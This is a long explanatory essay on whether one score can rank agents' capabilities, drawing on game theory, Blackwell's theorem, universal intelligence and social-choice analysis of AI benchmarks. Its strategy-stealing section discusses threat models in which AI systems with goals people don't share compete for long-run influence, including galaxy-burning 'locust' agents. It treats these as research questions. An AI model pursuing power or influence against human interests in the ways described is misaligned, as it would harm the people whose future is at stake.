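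The formula changes at larger disadvantages. *Errata* (Roberson, 2010) gives the share as 2/n − 2S/(n²W) when the weaker total W is between 1/(n−1) and 2/n of the stronger total S. Six units against nine on three fields is on the 2/n boundary, where both formulas give one third. When W is 1/n of S or less, the stronger side can match the rival's entire army on every field, and *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2010) calls the game trivial.

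For commanders who play perfectly, a single number therefore predicts the average share of the fields, but not the probability of winning a majority. A side that expects to take one field in three might take exactly one every time and never win the war, or it might take two half the time and none otherwise, and win half its wars. Majorities are much harder to analyse, and Paarporn and Marden report that theorists have worked out optimal play analytically only for three fields. Armies made of whole units, like those in the table, are also hard to analyse. *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (2024) describes a general solution for them as still elusive.

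Adding luck makes the prediction simpler. In a version that Lawrence Friedman published in 1958, and that Kovenock and Roberson describe, a commander's chance of taking a field equals that commander's share of the forces there. Both sides do best to spread their forces in proportion to the fields' values, without randomising or leaving any field empty. The weaker side's expected share of the value equals its share of the combined forces, so an army half the size of its rival gets a third of the value instead of the quarter it would get without luck. Luck helps the weaker side, but it also removes the reward for guessing where the rival has few forces. The freedom to choose where to push makes a single score a poor predictor when a tiny advantage is enough to take a whole field, but not by itself.

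### Resources, attack and defence

In these games a commander's total is given at the start, but a real agent's total depends on both its capability and its resources. Yudkowsky wanted to compare minds with equal resources, which is reasonable for judging which mind is better designed, but competing agents rarely start with equal resources. If A gets twice as much out of each unit of supplies as B but has only a third as many units, A has two thirds of B's effective force. A forecaster who knows only how capable each agent is would wrongly pick A to win.

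It also matters whether an agent can move its resources. Paarporn and Marden analyse a variant in which one side has to place some of its force in advance, where the opponent can see it. To simplify the game, they require each side to keep to its budget only on average. Two equal forces that can both move split the value evenly. If one of them is entirely fixed and visible, it gets nothing, because the opponent knows exactly how much force it takes to win each field. The fixed force needs to be twice the size of the opponent's to get half the value.

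Attacking or defending can give an even larger advantage. Suppose that, in the same simplified game, a defender must hold all n points while an attacker needs to break through at only one. The defender does best to put the same randomly chosen amount on every point, and the attacker does best to put everything on one point picked at random. The defender then does as well as it would in an ordinary game against an attacker with n times the resources. With ten points, a defender with five times the attacker's resources holds all of them only 25 per cent of the time. If the two agents swap roles, the one with five times the resources breaks through 99 per cent of the time.

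No score based on the agents alone can account for both results, because the agent with more resources is the underdog in one role and almost certain to win in the other. A forecaster could add the role as a separate input, as chess forecasters can allow for who has the white pieces. This would be sensible, but the forecaster would need to know how much to adjust for role in each kind of contest, and here that depends on the number of points to be defended.

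When a third agent is involved, a player can sometimes get a better result with a smaller budget. Paarporn and Marden describe two players who fight a common opponent on separate fronts, where the opponent divides its forces after seeing theirs. In some cases one player can give part of its budget to the other and both do better, because the opponent moves forces away from the giver and towards the recipient. A player never benefits from simply throwing resources away.

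### How much could each player get?

Another approach is to measure what an agent could achieve given what everyone else is doing. Researchers call this quantity POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extends it from a single agent to several. A player's POWER is

the average, over the goals the player might have, of the highest expected reward the player could get if the others' strategies stayed fixed

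When two players compete for a fixed prize, their POWER can add up to more than the prize, even though one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose Ann and Ben play rock-paper-scissors for a prize of 1, which they split if they tie. Ann always plays rock and Ben always plays scissors. Ann's POWER is 1, because the most she can get against scissors is the whole prize, which she already wins. Ben's POWER is also 1, because he could win the prize by switching to paper. Their POWER adds up to 2, although the prize is only 1. Stavrianos gives the example of two chess beginners, either of whom could easily win by playing perfectly against the other's actual moves.

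He proves that in any constant-sum game, where the rewards always add up to the same amount, the players' POWER adds up to at least that amount. The two are equal only at a Nash equilibrium, where every player is already responding to the others as well as possible. Otherwise the total is higher because mistakes are counted twice. Ben's POWER includes the prize he would win by correcting his mistake, and Ann's includes the prize she gets because he made it. If both players chose rock, paper or scissors with equal probability, neither could expect more than half the prize however they played, so their POWER would add up to 1.

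POWER is therefore a poor guide to who will win. Ann beats Ben every time, yet their POWER is equal. As one of the post's readers noted, POWER measures how well a player could do with everything else fixed, not whether the player will win. Stavrianos explains in the discussion that improving your own play leaves your POWER unchanged and reduces your opponents'. A more skilled agent leaves less for others to exploit, so a forecaster can judge Ann's skill from Ben's POWER.

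Alex Turner, who mentored the project, first considered asking what a player could secure if everyone else worked against it, but decided that this wasn't quite right. John von Neumann proved that in a two-player constant-sum game these guaranteed amounts add up to the prize. But they assume that both sides play perfectly, so they depend on the rules and starting positions, not on how well anyone actually plays. In rock-paper-scissors, the guaranteed amount is half the prize for any player, whether Ann, Ben or a world champion.

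### Winning conflicts and getting what you want

So far we have treated a contest as another setting where an agent steers towards outcomes it prefers. In *Three Notions of "Power"*, Wentworth argues that prevailing over other people and bringing about outcomes are different abilities. He calls one of his three kinds of power dominance, meaning the kind a dominant animal has, not scoring at least as well on every task. His example is Zhu Di, a fifteenth-century emperor of China, who could command obedience throughout his empire but sent foreign envoys home with gifts often worth more than the ones they had brought.

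Another kind of power is bargaining power, which in practice mostly means money. Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, sold the company to Facebook for $1 billion when it had 13 employees, so he presumably had a lot of money and few people to command. The last kind is getting what you want. In 1774 the English farmer Benjamin Jesty infected his wife and children with cowpox to protect them from smallpox, twenty years before Edward Jenner made the technique popular. Louis XV of France, who had far more authority and wealth than Jesty, died of smallpox that same year.

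Wentworth thinks that a single scale fits dominance and bargaining power fairly well. Animals that compete for rank tend to form a consistent order: if Bob backs down to Alice and Carol backs down to Bob, Carol usually backs down to Alice too. In a large market almost everything has a price, so each trader's bargaining power is roughly a budget. But he doesn't think the ability to get what you want lies on one scale, even approximately. Jesty's knowledge of cowpox would not have helped him prove a theorem or reverse ageing. (Wentworth does allow that skill at problems nobody yet understands might be a single dimension.)

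This is a problem for anyone who hopes to forecast conflicts from optimisation power. Jesty's result would score well in bits, because very few families at the time could have made themselves safe from smallpox, yet he would have had no chance against Louis XV in a dispute over a field. These are consistent because the farmer and the king were not competing over smallpox, and one man's safety took nothing from the other. An agent can score as many bits for a task like Jesty's as for beating a rival, but only beating a rival is direct evidence about who wins a conflict.

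The kinds of power aren't completely separate, because agents can convert one into another. A commenter on Wentworth's essay pointed out that money can buy a gun and a gun can be used to extort money. The commenter also argued that the important part of dominance is the ability to make credible threats, which would still matter among very intelligent agents. Wentworth expects such agents to rely more on other ways of coordinating, such as markets. The commenter seems right that threats don't depend on an animal instinct to back down, but that doesn't settle how often capable agents would use them.

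In either case, an agent that is good at getting what it wants can use that skill against a rival only by turning it into something that helps in the conflict. Jesty would have found this hard because most people couldn't tell real protection against smallpox from the many fakes, so he could hardly have sold his knowledge to pay for lawyers or soldiers.

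## When is one agent sure to do at least as well as another on every task?

Dominance would avoid most of these difficulties, because no weighting of the tasks could put the dominated agent ahead. But nobody can test two agents on every task, so a claim of dominance needs an argument that also covers untested tasks. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell found such an argument for agents that differ only in what they know.

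### Adding noise to a barometer

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a storm each day. Castaway A has a barometer that is right 80 per cent of the time in either weather, and B has one that is right 70 per cent of the time. A can imitate B's barometer by rolling a die after each reading and reversing the reading on a six. The reading that results is right with probability

0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7

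So A could use its own barometer and a die to imitate whatever B does with its barometer, and would get the same results on average. B can't imitate A, because randomly reversing the readings of a barometer that is right 70 per cent of the time doesn't make it right more often.

How much A gains depends on the decision. Suppose that moving to a sheltered camp uses one day's food, and that a castaway caught by a storm in the exposed camp loses four days' food. A should move only when its barometer forecasts a storm, and it then loses 0.9 days' food on average. B should ignore its barometer and move every day, using one day's food each time, because if it stayed after a forecast of calm it would still have a 30 per cent chance of losing four days' food. If a storm destroys ten days' food, A should also move every day, so its better barometer gives it no advantage. A's barometer is never worth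 less than B's, whatever the decision.

Blackwell's theorem generalises this. One source of information is at least as good as another for every decision-maker in every decision problem exactly when adding noise to the first can produce the second. One direction of the theorem is easy to prove, because someone with the first source can add the noise herself and then decide as she would have with the second (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017, *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*).

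The other half is harder to prove. If no way of adding noise to A's source produces B's, then B does better at some task. We can see why by treating each of B's readings as an action to take, so that B's source gives a certain chance of each action in each state of the world. The combinations of chances that A can achieve form a region with no dents or holes, because A can randomise between any two of them. By assumption, B's combination lies outside that region, so a flat surface separates the two, and the slopes of the surface can serve as the payoffs of a task at which B beats A. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, use a similar argument to extend this half to continuous quantities.

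Blackwell proved the easy half in general in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), but proved the hard half only for two possible states, such as storm and calm. By 1953, Sherman and Stein had proved the hard half for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell gave a new proof without that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

### Knowledge that can't be ranked

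In most pairs of agents, unlike the two barometers, neither agent is sure to do at least as well as the other on every task. Suppose a crate has washed up in one of three coves, each equally likely. A can see only cove 1, and B can see only cove 3. If the task is to say whether the crate is in cove 1, A is always right, while B is right two thirds of the time, which is no better than answering "no" without looking. If the task is to say whether it's in cove 3, B is always right and A is right two thirds of the time. Neither can imitate the other by adding noise, because A can't tell cove 2 from cove 3 and B can't tell cove 1 from cove 2.

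The two would get the same score for amount of information, since each view provides about 0.92 bits about where the crate is. They also tie if the task is to name the exact cove. But on each yes-or-no question, one of them is clearly better.

Two sources can be equally accurate about the same question and still not be comparable. An example from Rauh and colleagues can be adapted to two storm alarms. One misses a tenth of storms but never sounds in calm weather, while the other never misses a storm but sounds on a tenth of calm days. If storms and calm are equally likely, both alarms are right 95 per cent of the time. If a storm means losing four days' food, as above, the alarm that never misses is better, with an average loss of 0.55 days' food against 0.65. If a storm means losing only one and a half days' food, the alarm that never sounds in calm weather is slightly better, at 0.525 against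 0.55.

An agent with far more information may still make worse decisions. Information theorists call one source "more capable" than another if it carries at least as many bits about the state of the world, whatever the probability of each state. Rauh and colleagues construct two sources, X and Y, where Y is more capable but less useful for one task. The agent earns 1 by choosing "left" in state 1 or "right" in state 2, and earns nothing in state 0. Each source has two possible readings and gives each one half the time.

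| Reading | Chance of state 0 | Chance of state 1 | Chance of state 2 | Best chance of earning 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X reads 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| X reads 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Y reads 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Y reads 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An agent earns 1/2 on average with X and 3/8 with Y, even though Y carries more information (about 0.66 bits, compared with about 0.31 for X). Much of Y's information helps the agent recognise state 0, where the choice of action makes no difference.

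We can rank more pairs if we care about fewer tasks. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) discusses an ordering, due to Erich Lehmann, for problems in which higher actions are more valuable in higher states, such as deciding how much food to store for a winter of unknown length. When Lehmann's order applies to two sources, it ranks them if Blackwell's does, and it also ranks some pairs that Blackwell's doesn't. It still doesn't rank the two views of the coves, because "Is the crate beyond cove 1?" and "Is it beyond cove 2?" are both problems of this kind, and A is better at one and B at the other. So even when agents differ only in what they know, we generally get a partial order.

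### The copying argument

The easy half of Blackwell's theorem also applies to differences other than knowledge. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do given what it has observed. Suppose A can carry out B's policy from the same position without using more resources, and nobody responds differently depending on which of them is acting. Then A can do at least as well as B on any task, because it can copy B whenever it has no better option. In the original castaway example, A scored 3 for building shelter and B scored 5. If A could build exactly as B does, it could always score at least 5.

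This is a powerful argument, because it covers tasks nobody has thought of yet. But it needs several conditions, and each can fail:

- A must be fast enough. If A needs an hour to work out what B would do, it can't copy the way B jumps clear of a falling tree.
- A must have the same resources. B's method of building a shelter is no use to A if it takes forty metres of rope and A has ten.
- A's body must be able to perform the actions. A person may understand perfectly how a gibbon crosses the forest canopy and still be unable to follow it.
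- A must know the policy. B may keep it secret, and watching B reveals only what it does in the situations that come up while A is watching.

The argument shows that A can do as well as B, but to be sure that it will, we also have to assume that A recognises when B's way is better than its own. For example, a talented cook who tries to improve every recipe may make worse dinners than a novice who follows the recipes as written.

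A computer program meets these conditions most clearly when it contains the other program as a component and has enough spare time and memory to run it. Agents that developed separately will rarely meet them, since each can usually do something that the other can't copy. Copying also guarantees only a tie, so to show that A does strictly better on some task, we need to find such a task.

### Why the guarantee fails in contests

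Extra knowledge can't hurt an agent that acts alone, because the agent can always ignore it, but it can hurt a player in a game if the other players know about it and change what they do. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel illustrate this with a card game they credit to Bassan and colleagues. Someone draws a card, which is equally likely to be red or black. Ann guesses its colour aloud, and then Ben guesses. If they guess the same colour, each gets $2. If they guess different colours, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

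If neither has seen the card, Ben does best to guess the opposite of what Ann guesses, and each gets $3 on average. If both have seen it, they both guess correctly and each get $2. We can use the same payoffs to work out what happens if only Ann has seen it.

| What Ann knows | Ann expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3 | $3 |
| The colour, and Ben knows that she knows | $2 | $2 |
| The colour, and Ben thinks she doesn't know | $6 | $0 |

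If Ben knows that Ann has seen the card, he copies her guess, and she ends up $1 worse off than if she hadn't seen it. She can't fix this by promising to ignore what she saw, because if Ben believed her and guessed the opposite colour, she would do better to break the promise and name the right one. Seeing the card gains her $3 if Ben doesn't know about it.

Ann never ends up behind Ben in the card game, even when her knowledge costs her money. Awaya and Krishna (2020) show in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* that the better informed player can end up behind in other games. In their example, two players decide separately whether to invest in a project whose value is −1, 0.75 or 2, each equally likely. (The paper allows any middle value between 0.5 and 1.) If both invest, each gets the project's value. A player who invests alone gets the value minus 1, and a player who stays out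 gets nothing. Player 1 knows the value exactly. Player 2 sees only a signal, which is always bad when the value is −1, always good when it is 2, and equally likely to be good or bad when it is 0.75.

Player 1 should stay out at −1 and invest at 2, whatever player 2 does. Given that, player 2 should invest after a good signal and stay out after a bad one. In the middle case, player 1 knows that player 2 is equally likely to invest or stay out. Investing gives player 1 an average of (0.75 − 0.25)/2 = 0.25, which is better than the 0 from staying out. But player 2 gets 0.75 when it invests and 0 when it stays out, for an average of 0.375. The two get the same amount in the other cases, so player 1, who has perfect information about the project, does worse overall.

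Player 2's signal is a noisy version of what player 1 knows, so by Blackwell's theorem player 1 would do at least as well at any solo decision about the project. In the game, player 1 also needs to know what player 2 will do, which perfect knowledge of the project doesn't reveal. The result depends on the numbers. If the middle value were below 0.5, player 1 would stay out in the middle case, and player 2 would sometimes invest alone at a loss.

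In both of these games the players' interests partly coincide. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, more information can't hurt the player who receives it, as Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel show by extending a theorem of Pęski's. A strategy that guarantees a player some result without the information guarantees the same result with it, whatever the opponent knows or believes. But this compares a player with a less informed version of herself, assuming that both sides play as well as possible, so it doesn't imply that the better informed of two players will win. Many contests also aren't zero-sum, because both sides can lose, as when two castaways fight over a spring and foul it.

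Extra options can hurt too. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that the power to bind oneself can be an advantage in a conflict. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers, A and B, race towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight on. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

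Suppose A throws its steering wheel out of the window while B is watching. A can now only drive on, so B swerves, because swerving gets it −1 and driving on gets it −10. A wins because it has fewer options than B. Having fewer options would never help on a solo task, since an agent with a steering wheel can do everything that an agent without one can. B can't do as well by copying A, because if B also throws out its wheel, both get −10. The tactic works only if B sees it in time and believes that A can't replace the wheel, and a score for A alone doesn't measure what B sees or believes.

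### The strategy-stealing assumption

In some games, copying does work against an opponent. In noughts and crosses, for example, the player who goes first can at least draw. Mathematicians prove this with a strategy-stealing argument. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be going second and follow that strategy. An extra mark never hurts, so both players would win, which is impossible.

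Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) borrowed the name for a claim about AI. The assumption is roughly that people whose AI systems share their goals could gain about as much influence over the long-run future as equally well-resourced AI systems with goals that people don't share, because any strategy that works for one side will work for the other. In the usual example, given in Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, a utilitarian competes with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Both gather resources in exactly the same way until the end, when the machine makes paperclips and the utilitarian makes happiness.

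If this assumption is right, the outcome of the competition depends on the agents' resources and abilities and not on their goals, which makes it much simpler to forecast winners from a score. But the assumption is far less secure than the argument about noughts and crosses, where the rules guarantee that both players have the same kinds of moves and that an extra move does no harm.

In 2020 the AI researcher Evan Hubinger tried to make part of the assumption precise by asking whether an AI system, or the procedure that trains it, is equally good at pursuing different goals. To measure how good an agent is at one goal, he compared it with a device that ranks the possible actions by how well they serve the goal and picks one at random from the top fraction. If the agent does as well as a random pick from the top eighth, it has −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits of optimisation power for that goal. (Hubinger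 asked for the smallest fraction at which the device does at least as well as the agent. Smaller fractions normally do better, so he presumably meant the largest.) He then took the standard deviation of the bits across all the goals that people might really have. If it is small, the system is compatible with strategy-stealing.

Suppose one system has 20 bits for making money and 4 for improving the world, and another has 11 for each. The first has the higher average, 12 against 11, but its standard deviation is 8 and the second's is 0. Hubinger worried about uneven systems like the first, even if they try to do exactly what their owner wants. He imagined the head of Google giving such a system more and more power because it is good at making money, while his hopes for the rest of the world go less fulfilled.

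Much of the discussion was about the baseline, as it was for Yudkowsky's measure. Hubinger suggested one that makes simple policies more likely than complicated ones. A commenter replied that if somebody in a very simple universe wrote a policy down in a prominent place, that policy would count as simple even if it ran to trillions of pages. Another pointed out that a system might work equally well for every goal but contain a description of its goal in its code. Complicated goals need longer descriptions, so the number of bits would vary even though the system's skill didn't. Hubinger agreed that the measure should correct for this. Someone else doubted that it should, because a system with its goal written into its code can't really be used for other goals until someone rewrites the code.

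A more basic limitation for our purposes is that Hubinger's measure captures how evenly an agent performs across tasks, not how well. An agent that is equally bad at everything has a standard deviation of 0. The measure also describes a single system rather than a group of competitors, as Hubinger acknowledged, so it can't show that equally able agents would do equally well against each other.

Carlsmith thinks an agent's goals might stop it from doing as well as a rival, even if it can copy the rival's strategy. His main example is an agent he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn all of it to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. An agent that wants to make paperclips could do the same, but it would have nothing left to make them from. It could try to agree with its rivals that nobody will burn galaxies.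 Most of them would gladly accept, but a locust would refuse because it wants to burn galaxies.

He lists several less exotic failures. An agent that refuses to lie or steal can't use strategies that depend on doing so. An agent that has to protect fragile human bodies has a weakness that its rival lacks. An agent that doesn't mind its successors having different values can skip the work of making sure they share its own. It may be easier to persuade people of some values than others, and agents that stop to reflect may lose to agents that don't, even if the hasty ones are making mistakes by their own standards. In most of these cases, the disadvantaged agent knows what its rival is doing and is clever enough to do the same, but it falls behind because copying its rival would mean giving up something it cares about.

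How serious this is depends on which rivals exist. Carlsmith admits that he is cheating a little by choosing the rival's values to suit his argument, and a rival with scruples would not have the same advantage. For locusts, it also depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space. A commenter who was about 80 per cent confident that defenders do estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith was wary of such confidence about space warfare.

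During questions after the talk, he said he didn't think there was a single metric of competitiveness. He said that A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, and that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. In the shark example, the winner changes because the environment changes, not because the animals form a loop.

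## Can performance on all tasks be averaged into one number?

When neither of two agents dominates the other, we can still rank them by averaging their results over many tasks. The most ambitious proposal, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), defines intelligence as success in a wide range of environments and turns that definition into a formula, which averages an agent's results over every environment that a computer program could simulate.

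### A score over every computable environment

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and the environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. An environment's total reward never exceeds 1. Because the rewards define the goal and measure success, each environment in this framework is a task.

There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more:

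score = sum over all environments of 2^(−complexity) × expected total reward

"Complexity" here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long string of random digits usually has no program much shorter than the string itself. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the definition needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes what each program does. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with 30 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with 40.

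They justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns should do well on average if simple environments count for more. (A complex environment isn't necessarily a difficult one. If an elaborate environment gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, doing nothing is a perfect strategy.)

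Legg and Hutter then estimate how various agents would score. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. A simple program that records which actions have led to the most reward, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit basic regularities in almost any environment. This ranking is sensible for a measure of generality. But Deep Blue would easily beat the simple program at chess, so the agent with higher universal intelligence can be almost certain to lose a particular contest.

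Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore looked for a version that could be used as a practical test.

### How the weights decide who leads

Suppose two agents have the following success rates.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.9 | 0.3 |
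| Repairs | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Average if navigation has weight 2/3 and repairs 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Average if navigation has weight 1/3 and repairs 2/3 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

A leads if navigation has more than 5/11 of the weight, and B leads if it has less. The success rates alone don't determine which weights to use.

With only these two environments in Legg and Hutter's sum, navigation would have twice the weight of repairs if its shortest program were one bit shorter, and half the weight if it were one bit longer. That two-bit change would reverse the ranking of A and B.

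Legg and Hutter argue that the choice of reference machine hardly affects complexity. A new machine can run any program written for the old one if it first loads a translator, so switching machines lengthens the shortest programs by at most the length of the translator, which they expect to be small for reasonable machines. A few extra bits hardly matter when estimating whether a string's complexity is nearer a thousand bits or a million, but they can change weights a lot. A task's weight halves with each added bit of complexity, so a ten-bit translator can reduce it by a factor of 1,024.

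### What the choice of machine can do

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score for a given reference machine, can get nearly the lowest score when a different machine is used.

To prove this, suppose AIXI's first action is to go left. Imagine an environment in which an agent that goes left first never gets any reward, and one that does anything else first gets the maximum reward forever. Choose a machine that gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight and shares the rest among all environments in their old proportions. AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.99. The same construction works with 99.9 per cent, or any other share below 100.

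The choice of machine can also give a bad agent a high score. Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, some machine gives it a score as close to the top as we like. That machine puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and withholds all reward after the first departure from it. If only a fixed number of steps count, there is even a machine that gives every agent the same score. Each of its programs begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions, and across all possible strings, every choice of actions does equally well.

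Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and it's fair to object that nobody would choose them, but it's hard to say what makes a machine natural. We could require short translators to and from a standard machine, but we would have to choose that standard, and the requirement may not help much. One of their rigged machines makes an optimal agent follow a chosen policy as long as the agent expects at least a thousandth of the maximum reward from it, and that machine needs at most about 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs. The definition therefore doesn't rule out that two everyday programming languages would rank real agents very differently, though the result doesn't show that they would.

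We can't rank policies by dominance either, because Leike and Hutter prove that no policy dominates any other across all computable environments. If two policies ever choose different actions after the same history, some environment produces that history and then rewards only one of the two choices.

Some critics also doubt Occam's razor, the principle behind the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's focus on decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects their appeal to this principle.

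### Equal weights and the no-free-lunch theorem

If the set of problems is finite, every problem can be given the same weight, but then the average can't distinguish between agents. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that any advantage a search method has on one class of problems is offset on the others. The theorem is often quoted without its assumptions, which are listed on the reference page *No Free Lunch Theorems*: there are finitely many places to look, the methods never look in the same place twice, and the average gives equal weight to every possible way of assigning values to places.

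For example, suppose each of three caves in a row either contains gold or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. Agents A and B each have time to look in two caves, and both start with cave 1. If it's empty, A tries cave 2 and B tries cave 3.

| | A finds gold | B finds gold |
|---|---|---|
| Six arrangements with at most one change along the row | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Two arrangements that alternate | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
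| All eight | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

B does better when neighbouring caves tend to match, and A does better by the same total amount when they alternate. A cleverer rule wouldn't help if all eight arrangements are equally likely, because the contents of one cave can't be used to predict the contents of the next.

The usual reply is that real gold runs in seams, so the alternating arrangements should count for less, and B's method is better. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a uniform average is strange because almost all strings of a given length have no pattern that would let a program shorten them much. At most about one in a thousand can be shortened by 11 bits or more. A uniform average therefore mostly measures performance on problems without patterns, and the paper argues that we don't care whether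 a learner fails at problems we don't want to solve. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some methods of classifying data do better on average than others if simpler problems have more weight.

However, *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) finds that giving simpler problems more weight helps some search methods, but only by quite a small amount as the number of places to look grows. The advantage is small because many simple problems are hard. If one cave in a thousand contains gold, about 10 bits are enough to specify which one, but an agent that doesn't know those bits may have to search nearly all the caves.

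The reply convincingly shows that one general-purpose agent can be better than another in a world with structure, but it doesn't show how much weight each part of that world should have.

### Tasks as voters

An average also needs scores in comparable units. If one agent answers more questions correctly and another answers faster, we can't average their results without deciding how much accuracy a second is worth. One way to avoid this is to rank the agents from best to worst on each task and use only those rankings. Combining them into an overall ranking is like counting votes in an election, with each task's ranking as one ballot.

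Elections have their own difficulties, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose three agents have taken three tests.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing | A | B | C |
| Climbing | B | C | A |
| Weaving | C | A | B |

Agent A does better than agent B at fishing and weaving, B does better than C at fishing and climbing, and C does better than A at climbing and weaving. Comparing each pair by who does better on most of the three tasks therefore produces a cycle, even though the ranking on each task is consistent and the agents have never competed against each other.

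The same thing happens in tests of AI systems. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 language models on questions in 57 subjects, treating measures such as accuracy, speed and brevity of answers as the voters. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. There was at least one such cycle among the models in 51 of the 57 subjects.

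In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not specific to majority voting. If there are at least three agents and at least two tasks, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

1. The rule accepts any possible combination of task rankings.
2. It always produces an overall ranking that covers every pair and contains no cycles.
3. If A beats B on every task, A ranks above B overall.
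4. The overall order of A and B depends only on the order of those two on each task.
5. No single task decides the overall ranking whatever happens on the others.

Majority voting fails the second condition, and averaging scores fails the fourth because the result depends on how far apart the agents are. In the navigation example, with equal weights, A averages 0.55 and B averages 0.5. If A's success rate at navigation fell from 0.9 to 0.7, A would still be better than B at navigation and worse at repairs, but its average would drop to 0.45, below B's.

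This isn't necessarily a fault. If the gaps between scores mean something, it would be odd to ignore them. Unlike an average of ranks, a plain average also has the advantage that adding a third agent can't change the order of the first two. In an example from Gordienko and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until they added Llama 2 to the comparison. Llama 2 was the least accurate model, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Adding it therefore lowered only Claude 3 Opus's speed rank, by one place, which was enough to reverse the overall order of the two. They found reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

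In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) distinguish benchmarks that average scores from those that combine rankings, and apply Arrow's theorem only to the second kind. But they found a trade-off in both kinds when they tested seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more model rankings differ between tasks, the more the overall ranking is affected by irrelevant changes. In *BenchBench* (2024), software by Social Foundations of Computation based on this research, adding weak models is one such change.

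The theorem is less of a problem when tasks largely agree. Arrow's first condition requires a rule to work for every combination of rankings, but many combinations never occur. If we can order the agents, say by size, so that each task has a best size and results get worse on either side of it, majority voting over an odd number of tasks never produces a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues also tried majority voting on many smaller sets of models. It always gave a consistent ranking with three measures of accuracy, but did so only 81 per cent of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. A single ranking is therefore safest when the tasks all measure much the same thing, but it is then least informative about general capability.

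### An election for agents

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, propose a framework called Voting-as-Evaluation, in which an evaluator chooses a voting rule according to the properties that matter most. They illustrate it with a pentathlon of archery, basketball, cycling, synchronised swimming and tennis. Three agents finish in these orders:

| Number of events | First | Second | Third |
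|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 2 | C | A | B |
| 1 | B | C | A |

A and C each win two events, so they tie on gold medals. They also tie at 6 points each if first place earns two points and second place earns one, and their Elo ratings are equal. But C finishes ahead of A in three of the five events, and ahead of B in three of the five. This makes C the Condorcet winner, the agent that beats each of the others in a majority of events. Some voting rules always choose the Condorcet winner if there is one.

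Under those rules, an agent can come top on each of two batches of tasks but not when the batches are combined. Points systems prevent this, but no rule can both prevent it and always choose the Condorcet winner without using chance. Lanctot and colleagues therefore favour maximal lotteries, a rule that does use chance. Imagine that two players each secretly name an agent, and the player whose agent did better on more tasks wins points equal to the difference. The rule gives each agent the probability with which a perfect player would name it. In the pentathlon, C gets a probability of 1. In the fishing, climbing and weaving example, each agent gets 1/3, which describes the cycle fairly but doesn't help us pick a winner.

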